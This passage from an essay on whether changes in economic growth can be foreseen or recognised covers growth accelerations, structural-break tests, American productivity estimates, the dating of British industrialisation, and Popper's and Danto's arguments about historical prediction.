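The evidence from journals, coal and the decline of farm work all comes from a country that did industrialise. An observer at the time would have seen many other things growing quickly in many other places. Hanson points out that economies often contain processes that grow much faster than the whole, but these almost always slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the growth rate of everything else.

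In the small-sector example, the early figures would be little help in predicting whether growth will speed up. Suppose the new sector stops outgrowing the rest of the economy when it reaches 1% of output, after about 122 years. Total growth then never exceeds 0.12% a year. Yet for those 122 years, every figure is the same as in the version where the sector takes over the economy.

Because transitions are rare, even a sign that seems quite reliable would probably give mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 fast-growing sectors will eventually transform the economy, a sign that appears in 90% of those 10 and in 10% of the others gives 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is correct. The true proportion of transforming sectors is unknown, but it is probably far below one in a hundred, since there have been only two great transitions in history.

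There were also false alarms. The Dutch Republic had large towns and cheap peat, but its growth stopped. Jones mentions ancient Rome and China, where bursts of invention and rising incomes came to an end. He suggests that societies sometimes created institutions that rewarded invention and later lost them. If so, a forecaster would have had to predict politics as well as technology.

To tell the rare lasting change from the rest, an observer would need a reason to think that a sector won't slow down. One approach is to ask what the sector will run short of. In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories can keep expanding because they need no land, and in Tepper and Borowiecki's calculation the fall in land's share of income has much the same effect. The test is sensible, but Mill applied it to manufacturing and misjudged how far industry could get around the shortage of land.

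### Predicting when countries speed up

With only two great transitions, nobody can measure how often a warning sign works. Individual countries provide many more cases, on a smaller scale. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched for sudden improvements in 110 countries, with starting dates between 1957 and 1992. They counted a growth acceleration when a country met three conditions:

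1. Income per head grew by at least 3.5% a year over eight years.
2. That rate was at least 2 percentage points higher than in the preceding eight years.
3. Income per head ended above its earlier peak, which rules out countries that were only recovering from a slump.

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005) found 83 accelerations in 60 of the countries they studied. On average, growth rose by 4.7 percentage points, and a typical country had about a 25% chance of starting an acceleration in any decade. Accelerations were much more common than economists had tended to assume, so a lack of cases does not explain why they were hard to predict.

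Hausmann and colleagues then tested the usual explanations. For each kind of event, the table shows the share of accelerations that coincided with it or followed within five years, and the share of such events that coincided with an acceleration or preceded one by up to five years. A favourable trade shock is an unusually large rise in a country's export prices relative to its import prices.

| Event | Accelerations that had this event | Events that had an acceleration |
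|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Change of political regime | 50.6% | 13.6% |
| Favourable trade shock | 27.5% | 5.1% |

A forecaster who treated economic liberalisation as the warning sign would have missed about six in seven growth accelerations, and more than four in five liberalisations would have been false alarms. Watching for regime changes would have caught half the accelerations but produced even more false alarms.

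Combining the signs helped only a little. The statistical model gave accelerations that did happen an average probability of 10%, compared with a base rate of 6.6%. Even this test was generous, because the model had been fitted to the same events it was used to predict. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that most accelerations have local and often small causes.

Many accelerations also faded. Of the 69 with enough later data, 32 were followed by growth below 2% a year over roughly the next decade, and in half of these, income per head shrank. Accelerations that followed economic reform were more likely to last, while those that followed a favourable trade shock tended not to. Even so, only about 9% of liberalisations led to a lasting acceleration.

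This evidence applies only indirectly to the great transitions. A poor country can speed up its growth by copying methods that already work elsewhere, while Britain had to develop many of them for the first time. Local accidents might partly cancel out in world totals, making world growth easier to predict than any one country's. But industrial growth began in one country, so local accidents there could have affected when it started. Economists who study recent accelerations also have national accounts, trade figures and dozens of cases, none of which a forecaster had in 1700.

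Some of the unpredictability may come from bad data, because warning signs can't predict accelerations that exist only in the statistics. When Hausmann and colleagues checked 56 of their accelerations against World Bank figures, 10 did not qualify. In their main data, Haiti's income per head grew by 12.7% a year after 1990, while in the World Bank's it fell by 5.0% a year. Only 45 of the original 83 accelerations still qualify in two updated sets of GDP figures. With those figures, trade shocks no longer help to predict accelerations, though the link between economic reform and lasting accelerations holds up better.

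## How long does it take to recognise a change in growth?

Someone who failed to foresee faster growth could still notice it after it had begun. The delay, or recognition lag, depends mainly on how large the change is compared with the ordinary ups and downs of growth. American economists took roughly five years to notice the two best-studied changes in their country's productivity. Industrial growth in Britain sped up so gradually that historians still disagree about when the change happened.

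### How many years of data it takes

Suppose an economy has long grown by 2% a year on average, and the average rises to 3%. Yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so about a third of years fall more than 1.5 points above or below it. One year of 3% growth is weak evidence that the average has risen, because growth would reach at least 3% in about one year in four even if the average were still 2%.

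Averaging several years removes much of this noise. The typical error of an average, called its standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. Statisticians usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, which gives this waiting time:

years = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in average growth)²

For a rise of one point, the wait is (2 × 1.5 ÷ 1)², or nine years. The table gives the wait for other rises and for a stricter standard of three standard errors.

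| Rise in average growth (percentage points) | Years to reach two standard errors | Years to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 225 | 506 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 81 |
| 1 | 9 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

A rise twice as large takes a quarter as long to detect. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, would be obvious from the first annual figures.

Nine years is a best case for a one-point rise. Luck could put the measured average above or below 3%, so after nine years there is only an even chance that it has passed the threshold for recognising the change. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 18 years. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the old average exactly. If the observer must estimate it from only 25 earlier years, the wait rises from nine years to 14.

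Statistical agencies also revise growth figures for years after first publishing them. If the first figures contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the wait rises from nine years to 13. Errors that all run in one direction lengthen the wait more. If the early figures miss half of the rise, the observer sees a rise of only half a point and has to wait 36 years.

### Searching for a break

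So far the observer has known when growth changed, which in practice nobody does. Tests for a structural break, a lasting change in the trend of a series, therefore search for the date as well:

1. Choose a possible date and calculate average growth before and after it.
2. Measure how much better the two averages fit the data than a single average does.
3. Repeat this for every other date, leaving out those near the start and end of the record, where one side has too few years.
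4. Take the date with the largest improvement, and work out how often chance alone would produce one as large.

When a test searches many dates for a break, the best candidate will look strong even in random data, so the test needs a stricter threshold. In a common version that searches the middle 70% of the record, the estimated change in growth must be about three standard errors instead of two. A rise of one percentage point then takes about 20 years to detect. With 50 years of data, this version can't identify a break in the last seven years.

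Checking the figures every year can reveal a change sooner, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. Even if growth never changes, ten yearly checks with a threshold of two standard errors have nearly a one-in-five chance of showing a change at least once.

Break tests can leave doubt even about changes that most economists accept. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) tested for a break in the growth of American labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. For businesses outside farming, a break as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 10% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. When they included farms, the figure fell to about 1%. Their test allowed for only one break, but American productivity growth had probably had two by then, in opposite directions. These partly cancel out when a test compares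 average growth before a date with average growth after it.

### When economists noticed the changes in American productivity

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports that productivity outside farming grew by nearly 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and then by about 3% again for a decade. Each change was about as large as the standard deviation of yearly growth. The formula gives four years to recognise a change of that size at two standard errors, and nine years at three.

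Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed about five years to recognise the full size of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, lowered its estimate of long-run productivity growth from 2.8% a year in early 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Academic economists began to agree on the slowdown only in the late 1970s. The delay probably did some harm. Many economists think that policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow, set interest rates too low and so added to the decade's inflation.

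The speed-up of the 1990s took about as long to recognise. The table shows the long-run growth rate, in per cent a year, that three sets of forecasters expected at the start of each year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
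| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

None of the three estimates was higher in 1997 than in 1995, although most economists now think the speed-up had begun by then. This is because the estimates were based on the figures available at the time. The next table shows how statisticians revised the official estimates of growth in each year.

| Figures published in | Growth in 1995 | Growth in 1996 | Growth in 1997 | Growth in 1998 |
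|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 0.2% | 0.7% | – | – |
| January 1998 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | – |
| January 1999 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| January 2000 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| January 2004 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

In early 1997, productivity growth appeared to have slowed. Two years later, the estimate of productivity growth for 1996 had more than tripled, partly because the government had changed how it measured output.

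Better figures would not have brought recognition forward by much, though. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes how economists changed their minds:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

With the figures available at the time, the rule gives 1.0% for early 1997 and 1.9% for early 2000. With the revised figures of 2004, it gives 1.7% for 1997 but still 1.9% for 2000. Accurate data would have removed the false slowdown, but a cautious economist would still have needed more years of fast growth. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) reach a similar conclusion about American data. Revisions often come several years late and add to the uncertainty, but later growth changes economists' view of the trend the most.

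Economists could have learned faster by giving more weight to each new figure, but they would then have reacted more to noise. This table shows the trade-off for the three weights that Edge and colleagues tried, assuming again that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Weight on the latest surprise | Years to learn half of a lasting change | Typical error from noise alone (percentage points) |
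|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 8.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.219 | 2.8 | 0.53 |

With the largest weight, the estimate for early 2004 is 3.2%, well above what any of the three forecasters believed.

### A model built to notice sooner

In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the New York Fed, tried to shorten the lag by using more kinds of data. They found that productivity figures alone gave too little evidence of a change. Economic theory implies that hourly pay and consumption per hour worked should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, so they looked for a change in all three. Their model assumes that the trend is always either fast (about 2.9% a year) or slow (about 1.3%) and calculates the probability of each.

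A simplified example shows why the extra data help. Suppose an observer gives fast growth a 10% chance, then sees three years of 2.9% growth. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, each year is about 1.8 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth, so the chance of fast growth rises to 38%. If pay and consumption data gave equally good and independent evidence, it would rise to 95%. Real series share some of their errors, so the gain is smaller. Adding share prices made the model's answers worse because the stock market is so volatile.

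When Kahn and Rich fed the model the data available each August, the probability of fast growth rose distinctly in 1998. By 1999 it was almost the same as the probability estimated with later data. They date the change to around 1997, so the lag was about two years. They think most economists accepted the speed-up only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing fairly well.

This test is less impressive than it sounds, because Kahn and Rich built the model after the speed-up. They already knew that American growth had switched between two rates, which nobody could have known in 1997. The model's performance since then is better evidence.

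In the third quarter of 2005, the model began to indicate that slow growth had returned, mainly because pay was growing slowly. Statisticians then revised pay growth upwards. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich put the probability of slow growth below 5% and described the earlier signal as a false alarm. But by August 2007, after further revisions, the model gave a high probability that slow growth had returned in 2004, so the 2005 signal had probably been correct.

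The model's estimates wavered again after productivity jumped in 2009. Kahn and Rich's *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (2011) reports that the probability of slow growth rose from about 40% to 90% with the revisions of August 2011, seven years after the slowdown began. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which Rich and Kahn wrote with a colleague, nevertheless credits the model with detecting this slowdown within about two years. That paper uses only the data from each August, so it leaves out the model's mistakenly reassuring result from November 2006.

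Economists are now asking whether American productivity growth has sped up again, perhaps because of AI. The model put the chance of fast growth at 41% in November 2024. Data from that August had still pointed to slow growth, but a revision then raised productivity growth since 2019 by about 0.2 points a year. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a similar model. It puts the chance of fast growth at the end of 2025 at 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity, which compares output with both labour and capital. Companies have been buying a lot of equipment for AI, which can raise output per hour without making the economy more efficient overall.

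Economists at the San Francisco Fed find some encouragement in the 1990s. When they use only data up to 1997, both probabilities are rising, though neither is conclusive, and the one based on labour productivity is again higher. But this compares the present with a single signal that turned out to be right. The Cleveland Fed lists several that turned out to be wrong, mostly around recessions. To judge the present signal, one would need to know how often similar ones have been wrong.

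Other evidence is mixed too. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the recent gains. Robert Gordon objected similarly in 2000, attributing about half of the late-1990s speed-up to the business cycle and much of the rest to the computer industry, though later research found that it had spread to other industries. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a lasting change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 is lower than that (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

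### Constant amounts or constant percentages

A break is a departure from a trend, so finding one depends on which trend we assume. All the tests above assume that productivity normally grows by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity instead grows by a constant amount each year. In the formula from the first section, this means B is −1, so percentage growth falls as the economy becomes more productive.

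They describe American productivity since the Second World War as rising each year by 2.5% of its 1947 level. The table follows from that.

| Year | Productivity (1947 = 1) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 1967 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% |

On this view, average growth would have fallen from about 1.9% a year in 1947–1973 to 1.3% in 1973–1995 even without a break. Labour productivity growth fell further, from 2.9% to 1.5%. A fall in the same proportion would have taken it to about 2.0%, so roughly two-thirds of the slowdown would have been expected. This comparison is rough, because labour productivity also depends on how much capital workers have. The speed-up of the 1990s is more surprising on this view, because growth should have kept falling.

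Jones and colleagues tested the idea by fitting two trends, growth by a constant amount and growth by a constant percentage, to data from 1947 to 1983 and forecasting the years to 2019. The constant-amount forecast was close, while the constant-percentage forecast was much too high. In most of the 23 countries they compared, the constant-amount model forecast better, and the constant-percentage model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. Professional forecasters' predictions also fit constant amounts better, even though economic theory usually assumes constant percentages.

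The two trends are hard to tell apart at first. If productivity initially grows at 2% a year, after ten years it has risen 22.1% with constant percentage growth and 20% with constant yearly amounts. This gap is about two standard errors if measured productivity is typically off by 1%. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate that it takes ten to twelve years to see the difference, assuming the observer knows the initial growth rate. It took much longer in their actual comparison, where American data from 1890 onwards were inconclusive up to 1960, partly because growth had sped up in the 1930s.

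That speed-up also limits their argument. The constant yearly amount itself more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, and neither model could have forecast this. They accept that the yearly amounts grow larger during industrial revolutions, so constant amounts can explain a gradual slowdown but not a transition. In Roodman's model, by contrast, B is above 0, so some acceleration is normal and an observer should report a break only when growth speeds up by more than the curve predicts.

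### When British growth sped up

Britain during the industrial revolution is a harder case, because nobody measured national output at the time. In 1955 Walther Hoffmann published an index of industrial output that accelerated around 1770, when the first spinning machines appeared. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole also found rapid growth in industry and in income per head from the late eighteenth century.

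C. Knick Harley argued in 1982 that these estimates gave too much weight to the most successful industries. Hoffmann had no figures for some industries and assumed that they grew at the average rate of the others, which in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Cotton output rose about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. If everything except cotton had doubled, total industrial output would have grown by about 2.1% a year with cotton starting at 3% of the total, and by 2.6% with cotton starting at 6%.

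By 1992 Harley and Nicholas Crafts had lowered the estimates of industrial growth to 1.5% a year for 1770–1815 and 3.0% for 1815–1841. Harley had earlier estimated growth in income per head at only 0.33% and 0.86% a year in the same periods. If income per head had not been growing before, and yearly growth was as steady as in the opening example, the rise to 0.33% would take about 83 years to reach two standard errors, and the rise to 0.86% about 12 years. Harvests probably made growth in eighteenth-century Britain much less steady. If the standard deviation of growth was twice as large, each wait would be four times as long.

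Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that Crafts and Harley's revisions left out industries that changed a great deal, such as glass, pottery and chemicals, and assumed slow growth in services. Peter Temin pointed out that Britain exported a wide range of manufactured goods, including silverware and soap, which would be strange if only cotton and iron were improving. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which a country with limited farmland and a fast-growing population would export such goods even if those industries were not improving. Most economic historians now accept something close to their slow growth rates.

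The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson have since estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the effect of plagues and population growth on wages. They find no productivity growth before 1600 and about 2% a decade for the next two centuries. Under the assumptions of the first table, a rise in growth from zero to 0.2% a year takes 225 years to detect, so an observer with perfect annual figures would have confirmed the change in about 1825, after growth had sped up again.

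The date of the British break therefore depends on the measure.

| Measure | When growth sped up |
|---|---|
| Productivity (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson) | About 1600 |
| Number of patents | 1757 |
| Industrial output (Hoffmann) | About 1770 |
| Industrial output (Crafts and Harley) | Mostly after 1815 |
| Income per head growing by more than 2% a year for decades | After 1945 |

Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, thinks no test can settle which of these measures is the right one. National income grew gradually, while patents and cotton output grew much faster. Mokyr still considers "revolution" a fair word, because almost any economic measure changed faster between 1760 and 1830 than in any period since the Black Death, and because the change lasted, unlike earlier periods of growth. Nobody in 1815 could tell whether the change would last.

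A country may industrialise without a break in its national growth figures. Crafts looked for a prolonged rise in the trend growth of industrial output in seven European countries and found one only in Britain and Hungary, though Germany and Russia clearly industrialised as well. Berg and Hudson concluded that either the estimates are poor or national growth rates are the wrong measure to use.

### What an observer could have concluded in 1700

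Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, and Paul Christiano discussed what someone with modern estimates of world output could have noticed by 1700. Kokotajlo used a series from Wikipedia in which output grew by 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. The only earlier period of faster growth was 1300–1350, at 0.47%, which he dismissed as recovery from earlier disasters. He therefore thought 1700 was the first time an observer might reasonably have suspected a lasting change.

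Christiano thought the signs were visible earlier. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even 0.14% was fast for a rate sustained over centuries. At that rate, world population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, but the usual estimates are around 50-fold. Christiano also rejected recovery from disasters as an explanation for the growth. The period 1000–1500 includes both the disasters and the recovery, so the disasters should have lowered its average growth rate.

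Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He had assumed that growth before 1700 was not much faster than at various earlier times, so an observer could attribute it to recovery and chance. He still thought that a fundamental change was clear once the figures for 1700 were available.

Kokotajlo's own series gives less support to Christiano than Britain does. The rates below come from its output figures.

| Period | Growth in world output per year |
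|---|---|
| 500–1000 | 0.11% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% |
| 1100–1300 | −0.11% |
| 1300–1700 | 0.28% |
| 1100–1700 | 0.15% |

World output grew no faster between 1000 and 1500 than in the five centuries before. Growth after 1300 starts from a low point, which makes it look very fast. Measured from the earlier peak in 1100, growth up to 1700 was only slightly faster than before. An observer who measured from 1300 would therefore have mistaken what was mostly a recovery for a new era.

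Christiano's British figures show an earlier change, but an observer in 1700 would have needed a reason to watch Britain rather than, for example, Spain, where population growth rose only from 0.11% a year in 1000–1500 to 0.13% in 1500–1700. The world figures are also too uncertain to show whether growth had changed by then. If the estimate for 1700 is wrong by 25% in either direction, output growth in the seventeenth century could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5% a year.

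Kokotajlo had raised the example to show that growth figures can lag behind important changes. By 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas and controlled the main sea routes, and people could have seen this without an estimate of world output.

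## Is historical change unpredictable in principle?

Poor records explain much of why people have struggled to foresee or notice changes in economic growth. But the philosophers Karl Popper and Arthur Danto argued that some limits would remain even for an observer with perfect records. Popper's argument is about knowledge that nobody has yet, and Danto's is about how we describe events once we know what followed. Both arguments are partly sound, but neither proves that a justified forecast of the industrial revolution was impossible.

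### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper used the word "historicism" for theories that claim to predict history by finding the patterns, laws or trends behind it. The best-known example is Marx's theory that capitalism must break down into socialism. Hanson's sequence of growth modes is a more cautious attempt of the same kind. Popper had long argued that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, follows Popper's own summary of the refutation:

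1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only find out tomorrow. An engineer who could have explained in 1700 exactly how to build an efficient steam engine would have invented it rather than predicted it.

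McDonough illustrates the argument with Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. But Condorcet, who wrote a few years before Malthus and knew no more about future farming, correctly expected new knowledge to keep raising the yield of land. He predicted an effect of future discoveries without knowing what they would be.

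### Predicting discovery without making it

Condorcet's example suggests a general reply to Popper. The second step of Popper's argument could mean that nobody can predict what people will discover, or that nobody can predict how fast knowledge will grow or how it will affect the economy. His reasoning about tomorrow's knowledge supports only the first claim, which is not enough to show that history is unpredictable unless the course of history depends on exactly what people discover.

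People often forecast the pace of discovery without knowing what will be discovered. The number of scientific journals was doubling about every 15 years after 1750, so a librarian in 1780 could have expected twice as many by 1795. Kremer's model uses only population size to predict how fast technology improves, without specifying any inventions.

The philosopher Louis Mink made a similar point about events in general. *What did Danto show?* quotes him as writing that "every event may be predictable under some description", though not under others. We may be able to predict that a famine will make people migrate, but not how many, when or where. Similarly, someone in 1700 might have had grounds to expect faster growth eventually, but not in Lancashire cotton mills after 1780.

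This reply works best when growth comes from many small discoveries. Suppose that 100 separate projects each have an even chance of raising output by 0.1% over a decade. Total growth will average 5% per decade and fall between about 4% and 6% in roughly 19 decades out of 20, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which projects will succeed. Now suppose instead that growth depends on a single discovery, which has a 5% chance of arriving in any decade and would double output. Growth again averages 5%, but output doubles in about one decade in 20 and doesn't grow in the others. A forecaster who doesn't know what the discovery is, or how close anyone is to making it, can't say much about when growth will come.

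Historians disagree about which of these cases is more like the industrial revolution. Koppl and colleagues' model, in which people steadily tinker with and combine existing goods, is closer to the first. Wrigley's account is closer to the second because it gives much more importance to coal and to engines that could turn heat into motion.

Popper's argument also still has some force because new knowledge can change the link between knowledge and growth. If Galor is right, better technology led parents to have fewer children, which is why the 1960 population forecast failed. A forecaster could have predicted the pace of invention correctly and still been wrong about population by billions.

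A forecast can also add to knowledge and so change what it predicts. McDonough argues that capitalists learned from Marx's books what was wrong with capitalism, which helped them prevent the revolution Marx expected. This argument is harder to apply to the industrial revolution, because hardly anyone predicted it. But von Foerster hoped his population forecast would persuade people to limit births.

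Popper thought some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Hansen and Prescott make this kind of prediction when they give the condition under which firms start using factories. Popper's objection applies to any claim about when productivity will meet that condition, because that depends on what engineers have yet to learn.

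The second step also relies on a view of the world as irregular. Popper contrasted clocks, which run predictably, with clouds, which keep changing shape, and thought the world was more like a cloud. McDonough takes this to mean that economists might predict the effects of a stimulus over the next few years, but certainly not over 50 or 100. That may well be true, but logic alone can't establish it. Finding out how far ahead people can forecast requires checking their forecasts, and the answer may differ between averages and details. For example, farmers in many places know which months are usually wet, even though nobody can predict the shape of next month's clouds.

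### Danto's perfect witness

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and instantly writes it all down. Danto pointed out that the chronicle would still lack many of the true statements found in history books.

| What the chronicler could write at the time | What only later events make true |
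|---|---|
| Rebels in Prague throw officials out of a window (1618) | The Thirty Years War began |
| A child named Isaac Newton is born | A great scientist was born |
| Jones plants a rose | Jones planted a prize-winning rose |
| Mill owners install spinning machines | The industrial revolution began |

Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements that describe one event by referring to a later one. Nobody in 1618 could have seen the fighting as the start of the Thirty Years War, because the war had not yet lasted thirty years. Haddock writes in *Danto's Dialectic* that Danto also counted every statement of cause and effect as a narrative sentence. By that standard, "Coal freed Britain from the limits of its land" is one, since it is true only if Britain later escaped those limits.

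If we define a transition as a lasting change in growth, "the industrial revolution began" is an especially clear example of a statement whose truth depends on later events. A witness in 1780 could count spindles and steam engines, but the statement is true only if growth also stayed fast for generations. If growth had stopped in 1830, historians would have described the same mills as part of another temporary expansion, like the Dutch one.

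Detecting a transition always involves some prediction. When economists decided around 2000 that American productivity growth had sped up, they were describing the previous few years but also predicting that the faster growth would continue. It did for a while, but growth slowed again around 2004.

### Why a forecast could still be justified

Danto's argument does not rule out foreseeing the industrial revolution, because there can be good reasons to expect a sentence to become true even if nobody can know it at the time. *Knowledge and Narrative* (Van den Akker, 2025) gives the example of an academic book that appears in 1965 and has become a classic by 1985. An enthusiastic reception in 1965 may be good evidence that the book will become a classic, and someone could reasonably predict this from it. Nobody can call the prediction correct until later, when there is evidence, such as the new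 edition in 1985, that the book has become a classic.

Haddock finds an ambiguity in the claim that historical knowledge needs a later standpoint. It could mean that one must know what happened afterwards, or that one must be living afterwards. Danto's examples show only the first. A believer in foresight can accept this and reply that some people know, or can reasonably estimate, what will happen. To rule that out, Danto would need an argument that the future cannot be known in advance. Popper's argument is one candidate, but it does not exclude forecasts of pace and effect.

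The growth accelerations that Hausmann and colleagues studied show what a justified estimate might look like. Of the 69 with enough later data, 37 were followed by growth of at least 2% a year over roughly the next decade. An economist who knew this record and saw a new acceleration could therefore have estimated the chance of such sustained growth at about 54%. This would be a modest forecast, made before anyone could truthfully say that a lasting acceleration had begun. Nobody in 1780 could have made this kind of estimate because there was no similar record of past industrial revolutions, but the logic of description did not rule it out.

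People may also fail to describe an event as later historians will because they do not have the right idea in mind. *What did Danto show?* gives the example of a trip Charles Darwin made to Wales in 1831 with the geologist Adam Sedgwick. They spent hours in a valley looking for fossils and noticed none of the scratched rocks and heaps of debris that glaciers had left there. Darwin later wrote that the signs were as plain as those of a burnt-down house. The facts about the valley were already settled in 1831, but Darwin and Sedgwick were not thinking of it as a glacial valley.

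Observers of early industrial Britain faced both difficulties. They could not yet know whether growth would last, however much they observed. Hardly anyone thought of the change as a faster rate of growth, and even Toynbee, a century later, did not. Thinking of it that way could have changed how people interpreted the evidence they already had.

*What did Danto show?* concludes that Danto's point has little practical importance, since everyone knows that undecided matters must wait and that new ideas may arise. This conclusion is about explaining events, and the paper deliberately leaves prediction aside. The point has at least one practical use in forecasting, which is that anyone who announces that a transition has begun should also say how likely the change is to last.

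### Can people tell what historians will find important?

Whether people can usually recognise historic events as they happen is partly a question of fact. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Predicting history*, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as travel plans. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or about one in 1,130, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American foreign policy.

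Two historians estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time by picking 22 features that diplomats had attached to cables, such as secrecy levels and requests for the president's attention, and combining them into a single weighted score. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables were about major events, including the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. But in the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to be among those the historians chose.

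The researchers then used the score to flag cables as historic and evaluated the results with a measure called F1, which combines the share of flagged cables that historians later chose with the share of chosen cables that had been flagged. Perfect prediction gives an F1 of 1, and a low value for either share brings it closer to 0. The last column is derived by arithmetic.

| Ordinary cables for each historic one | F1 using the importance score | F1 from flagging every cable |
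|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Diplomats' judgement looks excellent when they have to pick the historic cable from a pair, but very poor when they have to find the few historic cables among two million. Warning signs of faster growth have the same weakness because transitions are also rare.

To imitate Danto's chronicler, Risi and colleagues also trained a computer model on the cables from 1973 to 1978. The model used each cable's text and thousands of other features to learn which kinds historians had chosen. The researchers then tested it on the roughly 322,000 cables from 1979, of which 168 were historic.

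| Result for 1979 | Importance score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged cables that historians chose | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged cables that they did not choose | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen cables that the method missed | 151 | 141 |

A cable that the trained model flagged was about 260 times as likely as an average cable to be one that historians chose, so historical importance is at least partly predictable. But the model missed five of every six historic cables. One of its worst misses was a cable from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Diplomats had filed it as routine administration, and it became important only because of later changes in gay rights, which is the kind of case Danto had in mind.

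Most of the importance score's errors were false alarms. Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, described the tendency behind them to Scientific American as "a kind of narcissism of the present". The trained model flagged 200 cables, of which 173 were false alarms. That count overstates the problem, because 83 of the 173 concerned the same subjects as cables the model had correctly flagged, and historians may have left these out only to avoid repetition. If these 83 count as successes, 110 of the 200 flagged cables were about important matters, though the number of missed cables stays the same.

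Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively correct. Their results support the claim that the importance of events is hard to predict, which goes beyond his point about how events can be described at the time. No success rate in predicting importance could refute his point that "the Thirty Years War began" was a description unavailable to anyone in 1618.

The test was too easy in one respect. The model learned from choices that historians made decades after 1979, which a forecaster in that year could not have used. The historians who built the importance score also knew how the 1970s had turned out, which may have influenced the features they picked. The test was too hard in other respects, since a cable is only a fragment of an event and official historians can print only a few cables. An economic transition leaves traces in many places over many decades, so observers have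 far more chances to notice it than they have with a single cable.

### How hindsight changes the past

People who study the industrial revolution already know that it happened, so they may be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff investigated this bias in 1975 in three experiments with Israeli students, and the study is reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003).

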